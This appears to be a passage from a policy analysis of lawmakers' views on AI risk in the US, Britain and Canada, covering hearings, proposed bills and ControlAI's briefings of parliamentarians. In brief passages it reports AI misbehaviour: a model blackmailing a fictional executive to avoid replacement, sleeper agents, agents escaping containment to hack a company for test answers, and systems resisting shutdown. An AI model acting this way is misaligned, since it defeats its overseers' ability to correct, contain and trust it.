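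Three witnesses followed. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the lobbying group AI Policy Network, argued that the United States was in one race with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of loss of control, and suggested a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected that developers could build extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, worried more that fear would slow America down.

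Members of both parties asked about these risks. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, and asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and development, and agreed with Beall that this was a critical red line. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether the blackmail experiment should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies do this research openly. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said such "sleeper agents" were very hard to find, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

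People who follow AI policy were impressed by the discussion. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called it the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' awareness would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

Members credited Beall more than any other witness, but he cannot have caused all of this. Krishnamoorthi showed his clip and announced his bill before any witness had spoken, and Dunn had already read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter. Some members seem to have arrived worried and used the hearing to say so in front of colleagues. That may matter as much as persuasion, because it helps make their concern common knowledge, which makes it safer for others to speak.

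Some members plainly thought AI was enormously important, but their alarm led them to focus on international competition rather than safety rules. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He concluded that the United States had to win, and asked about the risks of putting data centres abroad and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the century's superpower, and wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

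Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether the riskiest uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark, the witness with the most specific forecast of powerful AI, answered that it was too early to require them because experts first had to design and agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

The next major vote on AI had little to do with superintelligence. A few days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, recounts that the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, but then backed out and sided with the Democrats. Children's safety and the states' right to make their own laws explain the result better than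 the hearing does.

### Two attempts to count

Advocates often cite the AI Policy Network's tracker of statements by members of Congress. According to the commonly cited figures, about 40 members have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and that number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, the tracker would include all 535 voting members within about 21 months of reaching 40. Growth must slow well before then, and the doubling time is little help in predicting how many members will eventually be convinced.

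The tracker counts mentions, but a member can mention loss of control once, in a question that an aide wrote, without taking it seriously. The tracker's keeper also has a stake in the result. Legis1, a service that follows lobbying, reports that one firm in the network's lobbying effort works on "raising awareness" of transformative AI, including the extreme risks of uncontrolled superintelligence, and a rising count is evidence that such work succeeds. The count may still be accurate, but an independent one would be more convincing.

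*What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from January 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about a risk to all of humanity, and how far competition with China drives their views. The post compared these scores with a standard measure of how left-wing or right-wing each member is. The project cost about $300.

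Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, or 28% of Congress. The author judged that only about 20 members took AGI seriously, and saw no partisan pattern among them. The post names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. But its notes show a clear division over what AGI would mean. They describe six of the ten Republicans, including Nancy Mace and Pete Ricketts, as concerned mainly or only with winning a race against China. Of the other eleven members, they describe only Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, that way. Members of both parties had come to believe that AI was important, but they disagreed about whether the danger was building it at all or letting China build it first.

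The scores are noisy, as the author acknowledges. A more basic objection, from a reader who works in politics, is that the study measures what members have said, and a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Members can also overstate their beliefs because talking about AI is good for their careers. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* quotes a Democratic consultant on ambitious politicians who run towards any technology in the news. Conversely, a member who worries privately but stays quiet gets a low score or none.

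The counts also depend partly on the hearing itself. The post lists Tokuda based on very few statements, and the only one it quotes is her question to Beall. One good witness at one hearing can therefore raise the apparent number of convinced members, whether or not they think about the subject again.

### Warnings and bills in 2026

Concern grew quickly in 2026, and events seem to have caused much of the increase. In the spring, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of its hacking skills. The news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Dave Min's office, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that had sent a sceptic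 to the Senate in 2023, did not expect AI to kill everyone, but he urged the government to fund safety research seriously.

Other members at the same table raised federal workers' use of chatbots, AI-generated pornography, energy use, and the possibility that an AI system with moral scruples might stop soldiers from killing. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how districts could attract AI companies. Members were plainly thinking about AI, but loss of control was only one of many issues they raised. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, already doubted that concern would lead to rules, saying, "I don't have faith in this institution."

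In July, during a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to their test. This was much closer to the specific harm that Lieu had asked for in 2024. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led dozens of lawmakers in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic, Common Dreams reports. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people close to the Senate's negotiations who said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a new bipartisan bill.

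Sanders went furthest when he and Casar announced a bill in early September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, and says the bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

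Sanders also invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. None of them came from an AI company. That was sensible if senators discount warnings from people who sell the technology, though a sceptical senator could also discount Tegmark because he has campaigned for caution for years.

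Khanna, who had asked about mandatory checks in 2025, now published a five-step plan. Semafor reports that the plan called for the government to certify new models, make companies liable for harm, impose criminal penalties and create a new federal agency. By mid-September members had a wide range of proposals to choose from. The table lists the main ones. It draws on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* from Rep. George Whitesides's office, and, for the Senate leaders' draft, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

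| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until regulations exist |
| Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch"; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Whitesides (Democrat), Harrigan (Republican) | Monitor how well frontier AI can do AI research by itself |
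| Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat), in draft | Give AI companies a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws |

Lieu and Obernolte, the two sceptics of 2024, are both in the table. Lieu now wanted the power to switch models off. Obernolte had moved less, because his bill would have companies publish plans but still avoids licences. In return, it would give the industry relief from state laws.

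All the sponsors of the first three bills except Casar were also among the 21 members whom the January study had picked out. This is modest evidence that members who take AGI seriously go on to propose laws about it, though announcing a bill can also get a member onto such a list. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were not on the January list, but LaCasse's sources thought their draft had the only realistic chance of becoming law before the November elections. Thune was the Senate majority leader, and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill.

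### President Trump's changing statements

Donald Trump's words did not match his administration's actions. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that gave the government 30 days to review powerful new models. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the order was a mistake but called it a fairly major win for those in the administration who worried about safety. Yet in mid-September, when company leaders were warning of danger, Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Roll Call reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies.

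Trump's tone softened within weeks. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

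Over the autumn, Trump became more willing to admit that a danger existed, but he still opposed strong binding rules. It is hard to say whether he had come to believe the warnings or had noticed that voters did, because the midterm campaign was under way. With the June order, the executive branch had set up reviews of frontier models three months before he publicly dismissed the danger. Concern about hacking was enough to prompt the order, which shows that a government can act on AI without its leader professing much belief in the worst risks.

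### What stood between concern and law

Some of the people who could block a bill remained unconvinced. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that the industry's talk of human extinction was overstated. He argued that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Along with Trump's posts, his comments support the narrower claim that belief is missing among those with the power to block a bill. Twenty or forty convinced members out of 535 cannot pass a law if the Speaker and the president are unconvinced.

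AI also remained a low priority in Congress during what looked from outside like a panic. On 15 September, amid wide newspaper coverage of the warnings, Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican senator, saw no proposal ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. Congress was also short of time, with only 33 working days shared by the two chambers left in the year as of 21 July (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

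The failure of the Senate leaders' draft is harder to attribute to disbelief in AI's importance. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar all wanted a bill, and two of them controlled its path to the floor. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz said, adding that this frustrated him.

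One difficulty was whether a federal law should override state ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, and some safety advocates disliked Obernolte's bill for the same reason. This dispute can get worse as people take AI more seriously, because a senator who thinks the risk is grave has more reason to refuse a weak national rule that would cancel stronger state ones. The state laws at stake grew that September, when California enacted two more AI safety laws, one of which provided for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models.

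Companies also influenced the talks, though not by opposing all regulation. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass "foundational" safety legislation. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about AI, had put the senators' agreement on hold. The sources are anonymous and the nature of the disagreement is unclear. If the report is right, senators had given a developer a large say over the terms of its own regulation. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, thinks company influence is the whole problem, because technology companies fund campaigns: "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it".

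Members who believed AI was important and wanted to act often lacked expert help. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that staff keep coming to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no further instructions.

None of these limits looks binding by itself. In June, a person quoted in Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* thought a bill could pass if Trump endorsed it and pushed for it. But in September the senators had not agreed on a bill for Trump to endorse, and even if they had, he was calling the problem a hoax. Congress also divides power more than most legislatures do. A prime minister with a solid majority could turn conviction into domestic law far more easily than Klobuchar or Hawley can, even in a country with much less control over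 the companies. The experience of Congress therefore doesn't show that belief achieves little elsewhere.

The November elections may change more in Congress than a year of briefings did, because they replaced some of the people who could block action. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Whitesides, Moran and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer are starting a House caucus on AI safety. Slotkin, whom the January study had listed as worried mainly about China, now wants a joint committee on AI modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. House Democrats have also been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power. One obstacle LaCasse mentions is winning over Democrats on committees that already oversee AI.

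## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers in Britain and Canada

The effect of briefing lawmakers is clearer in Britain than in the US, where members of Congress grew more worried about AI during a run of hearings, hacking incidents and resignations, and nobody can say how much of that change came from the briefings. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has met British lawmakers one at a time since autumn 2024, asked each of them to sign a public statement, and counted the signatures. By May 2026, 125 had signed. Some of them went on to press the government for an international moratorium on superintelligence and for emergency powers to shut down AI systems, but ministers agreed to neither. One ControlAI employee has used the same method in Canada.

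### The method, step by step

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians and has published two accounts of it. The earlier one, by García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, explains how the meetings come about and what happens in them. The whole method has five steps:

1. Outreach: García Martínez began with parliamentarians who were known to be interested in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected, and she advises writing again and again to those who don't reply. She tries to end each meeting by asking for the name of a colleague.
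2. Briefing: two ControlAI staff usually spend about 45 minutes explaining how companies develop AI systems, why experts fear losing control of them, and what a lawmaker could do.
3. Signature: they ask the lawmaker to support a three-paragraph statement.
4. Public statement: supporters write articles, talk to the press or raise the risk in a debate.
5. Parliamentary action: supporters ask ministers questions, secure debates and propose changes to bills.

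The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. ControlAI treats a signature as a test of real interest, because British politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. It also wants supporters to know about each other, so that concern about superintelligence becomes common knowledge in Parliament.

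Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives the shares as 42% MPs, 35% members of the House of Lords, and 22% members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

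The most recent detailed figures come from lgonza and a co-author, two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They count more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, with about three staff doing the work. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

About 48.5% of the politicians who met with ControlAI and had not already backed its campaign signed after the meeting. The rate excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began. At that rate, roughly 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come some other way. lgonza and the co-author attribute between five and ten of those to emails from constituents. The rest may have come from politicians who followed a colleague's example or already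 agreed with ControlAI.

### What lawmakers did not know and what persuaded them

García Martínez judged that 80–85% of the first 70 or so parliamentarians briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. One staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Some people thought an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Parliamentarians were also very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to.

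These reports support Segerie's claim that many policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the worst risks, and they suggest that a shortage of staff is a reason. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. García Martínez calls capacity "the main limiting factor". A lack of state capacity can therefore keep policymakers from believing that AI is important, and a free 45-minute briefing can get round this problem, one office at a time.

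García Martínez found that lawmakers' reactions depended heavily on whose warning she passed on. If she simply said that AI could cause human extinction, they would ask her, a stranger from a campaign group, to prove it. So she gave them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and let them read the names of its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When some lawmakers replied that chief executives exaggerate to attract investors, she pointed to Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had risked losing shares worth millions. She also quoted Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had said in Munich in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

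Other parts of the briefing were more about voters than AI. García Martínez brought newspaper articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. A politician who signs after seeing that poll may have come to believe in the danger, or may be signing because caution is popular, so ControlAI's figures don't show how many lawmakers changed their beliefs.

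She noticed little difference between the parties. A lawmaker's background mattered more, for example whether they had studied computer science or worked on environmental problems. Many lawmakers also wanted to know what they could do. One stopped her halfway through an explanation and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions possible next steps much earlier in the conversation.

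### A slow start and faster growth

The first signatures were the hardest to get. Early supporters could not point to any colleague who had signed, so taking a position felt risky, and ControlAI was still working out how to explain the problem. García Martínez says growth from about ten supporters to 40 or 50 was steady and depended on how many briefings ControlAI gave. After that, each new signature took less effort. Supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents used ControlAI's website to write to their MPs.

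Support should spread this way if lawmakers had been keeping quiet because they thought they were alone. Zelizer found a similar pattern among American legislators, who were more likely to back a bill when an office-mate had heard a briefing on it. The rising success rate also fits this explanation. In May 2025, one in three lawmakers signed after meeting ControlAI, and a year later the overall rate was close to one in two. If both rates were calculated the same way, about 23 of the first 70 lawmakers signed and about 55 of the next 90, or roughly 60%. But the rise could also reflect the briefers' extra year of practice and more alarming news about AI.

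García Martínez also wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the totals don't show this. ControlAI had more than 100 supporters in February and 125 on 5 May. On 30 July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as more than 125. Perhaps the staff had largely moved on from collecting signatures to legislation. If not, the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade seem to have already signed.

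### The House of Lords debates superintelligence

The Lords held two debates on advanced AI in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, he asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, and cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. That warning may carry weight with people who suspect AI companies of exaggerating, because the head of MI5 isn't selling AI.

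The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, introduced it, and both he and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee thanked ControlAI for its support. Hunt argued that states had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in times at least as tense as these. He also recalled the Warnock committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Hunt thought Britain could again set a rule before the technology made it necessary.

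In the Parallel Parliament transcript, several peers who took the danger seriously did not think a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, agreed that catastrophe was possible and thought a moratorium would be "highly desirable". But she expected the United States to block one while Donald Trump was president, and proposed requiring companies in Britain to report what they were doing with AI. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), called a moratorium unenforceable. He wanted the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI and to consider forcing companies to let the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examine their models. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, replied in effect that a moratorium would be very hard to achieve but that there was no alternative.

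Neville-Jones and Tarassenko turned to measures that Britain could take by itself, as one would expect of people who believe in the danger but think their country lacks leverage. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, objected for different reasons. He did not want to suppress research into superintelligence, and he doubted that Ofcom, the regulator for online services, could take on such a job when it was already struggling to enforce online safety law.

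Ministers gave several reasons for doing little. On 26 January, the government told the Lords in answer to a question that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In the debate three days later, the minister argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026). On 3 February, Lord Leong told peers that the government would legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). The first answer suggests that the government did not fully believe the warnings. A minister who did believe them could still have given the other two answers, if they thought regulation would reduce investment in Britain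 and the country's influence.

### The amendment on emergency shutdown powers

The campaign came closest to changing the law with new clause 12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help and put it forward on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

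Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text of the clause, which would have let the technology secretary acquire "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in it, during an emergency. An emergency meant that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result threatened large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, and the operator could have gone to the High Court. The government would also have had to publish a report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies,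 including superintelligent AI.

Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that the power would cover both AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligence in British data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The clause's text seems narrower, because it applied only to AI already available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and only after a network had been compromised. It would probably not have covered a company training a superintelligent model in private until something had gone wrong. It also could not have applied to a model running in an American data centre.

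MPs debated the clause on 16 June. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, pointed out that the Trump administration, which was not known for strict regulation, had just restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models on national security grounds. She also compared AI with social media, which the government was only now banning for under-16s. The minister said he recognised these concerns but that the bill already dealt with them, because it let the government order regulated organisations "to cease using and isolate an AI model" when a compromised network threatened national security (Hansard, 2026). Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss it further.

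The House never voted on new clause 12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote. The government defeated each by at least 84 votes, and the bill then passed its last Commons stage without the clause.

The minister's answer was reasonable, since the bill's powers overlapped with much of what Sobel wanted. The clause would have added equipment, drills and regular reports to prepare for an emergency. A government that thought an AI emergency likely would presumably want those things, so its refusal may show that it gave the problem low priority. But governments also routinely reject backbenchers' amendments, including ones they partly agree with.

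### Canada

ControlAI's Canadian campaign has depended on one person, Samuel Buteau. According to lgonza, one staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. That is faster than the British team and much faster than ControlAI's small American team. The American team met 18 members of Congress in a similar time, though it also briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie says Buteau formed a group of MPs from several parties who signed ControlAI's statement. In June 2026, more than 30 lawmakers campaigned to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a much stronger demand than the British statement's call for regulation.

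Both lgonza and Segerie credit the meetings for several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. If they are right, one employee put the subject on a national parliament's agenda in less than a year. But both are sympathetic to ControlAI's approach, and committees choose their subjects for many reasons. Canada is also home to Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, so its lawmakers had heard about the danger from a respected source long before Buteau arrived.

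During the campaign, the Canadian government worked on AI mostly in other ways. It set up a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany, and its AI minister went to the February 2026 summit in Delhi to discuss partnerships with India. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, complains that Canada went to the summit without a functioning AI law. The previous attempt at one, Bill C-27, died in January 2025, before Buteau's campaign began, so its failure is not evidence of whether briefings work. Nine months is also a short time in which to expect a new bill.

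The think tank attributes the missing law to industry pressure, which has little to do with whether ministers believe in superintelligence. It says that industry dominated the consultation on Bill C-27, and that governments weaken their rules when companies threaten to invest elsewhere. It also cites a count of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about other countries' digital rules, with Canada among the main targets. Even if Buteau fully convinced a Canadian minister, the minister would still face that pressure. The think tank argues that middle powers have more leverage than they use, through competition law, consumer protection law and government purchasing, and that they could use it better together. Those tools could change how companies sell AI in Canada, but it is less clear that they could stop an American company from building superintelligence.

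### How the campaign compares with eight others

lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI's British campaign beside eight others and concluded that its speed of recruitment was "at or near the top". They disclose that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money.

Four of the eight campaigns asked national politicians to put their names to a position, as ControlAI did. The figures for the other four measure different things. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Conservative Environment Network and the anti-poverty charity Results UK built up membership groups over decades. The monthly rates in the table are calculated from lgonza's figures.

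| Campaign | Aim | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |
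| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 | 1.4 |

ControlAI does well on total supporters, but about a quarter of them sit in devolved legislatures and about 46 more are in the Lords. Among MPs alone, it recruited no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Its advantage in staff time is also smaller than it first appears. ControlAI won about 31 supporters per year of work by its parliamentary staff, compared with 17 to 29 for the People's Pledge and 22 to 45 for Zero Hour. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez was already briefing parliamentarians in September, and counting from then lowers ControlAI's rate to about six a month.

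It is still surprising that ControlAI kept pace with Zero Hour, because it had only three people, no contacts in Parliament and a subject that many lawmakers had never heard of. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a public that already favoured a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

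A campaign can also recruit quickly without influencing policy. The two campaigns in the table that got what they wanted were the Big Ask, which helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge, which contributed to the EU referendum. Both had strong public support. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their party leaders over the referendum in 2011. Those MPs had a political incentive to act as well as a belief. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026.

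### What a signature is worth

Lawmakers risk little by signing ControlAI's statement. Its most alarming sentence reports what scientists and company heads have said, and a Labour MP could read the final paragraph as a reminder of a promise the party had already made. The statement doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence, although ControlAI now does. Supporters can also want quite different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean both formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

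Fewer lawmakers have taken later steps that require more than signing the statement. Even if all 11 co-sponsors of new clause 12 had signed it, they and Sobel would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who had. No MP has yet had to vote against the government on the subject, because the clause never went to a vote. But a few of ControlAI's supporters have done much more than sign. Hunt, Fairfax and Sobel gave the subject parliamentary time that they could have used for something else.

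The lawmakers who met ControlAI also chose to do so. By lgonza's figures, the 125 signatories are 8.9% of all British parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, so some nine in ten had not had a meeting. Those lawmakers may be less interested or less sympathetic than the ones who had, and the 48.5% success rate probably wouldn't hold for them. García Martínez found that most of the people she met knew little about AI, which is some evidence against this because it means they were not already convinced. But someone who knows nothing about AI can still be inclined to distrust technology companies. ControlAI could test this with little effort by inviting lawmakers in a random order and comparing what they say in Parliament before and after they are invited.

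García Martínez acknowledges that events were making people more worried about AI anyway, and mentions the visible pace of progress and AI tools that produced sexualised fake images of people. But the biggest shocks came too late to explain most of the results. More than 100 lawmakers had signed and both Lords debates had taken place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, and signatures did not obviously speed up afterwards. The meetings probably brought many lawmakers to the subject earlier than the news would have.

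A larger problem is that most of ControlAI's supporters don't run the government. In Britain, ministers decide which bills Parliament has time for and can usually count on their party's votes. Viscount Camrose, one of the best-known supporters, used to be the minister for AI, but he signed when his party was in opposition. From October 2024 to the end of 2025, official records list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 such meetings at the technology department, where all non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office and written a bill for a backbencher to introduce. Still, if a few dozen ministers and senior officials decide AI policy, ControlAI has mostly been talking to people outside that group.

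### Whether to name extinction openly

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and staffers, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word because she thought it accurately described what leading experts feared, though at times she doubted it would work. She thinks advocates should say the same thing to every party and not soften a central message because a handful of people dislike it.

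Segerie mostly agrees. He says that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction with him in private are vaguer in public. His own, CeSIA, took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, and he now thinks that was a mistake. One of his arguments is that an official who adopts a recommendation without understanding the reason for it cannot defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

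Others prefer to start with problems that people already care about. Segerie cites a 2025 report by Seismic, *On the Razor's Edge*, which suggests that people may come to worry about catastrophic risks through concerns about job losses or mental health. One of his commenters argued that, instead of dismissing racism in AI systems as a lesser problem, advocates could explain that companies can't reliably stop it, which is a failure of control. Segerie accepts that bluntness is sometimes wrong in a first meeting, especially if an official might agree to a useful measure without believing in the worst risks. He also admits that international institutions are less likely to invite groups they see as campaigners.

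ControlAI has shown that the word "extinction" doesn't stop lawmakers from signing a statement. Nobody has tested whether a milder statement would have attracted more of them, or whether those who signed a milder one would have done less afterwards. ControlAI's record suggests that frank and milder language can work together. Its briefings were frank about extinction, but new clause 12 was mainly about cyber-attacks and power cuts, and mentioned superintelligence only in the part about regular reports. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that the clause could have introduced the first legal definition of superintelligence, but MPs who cared only about protecting hospitals and banks from hackers could also have supported it.

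### Researchers and advocates

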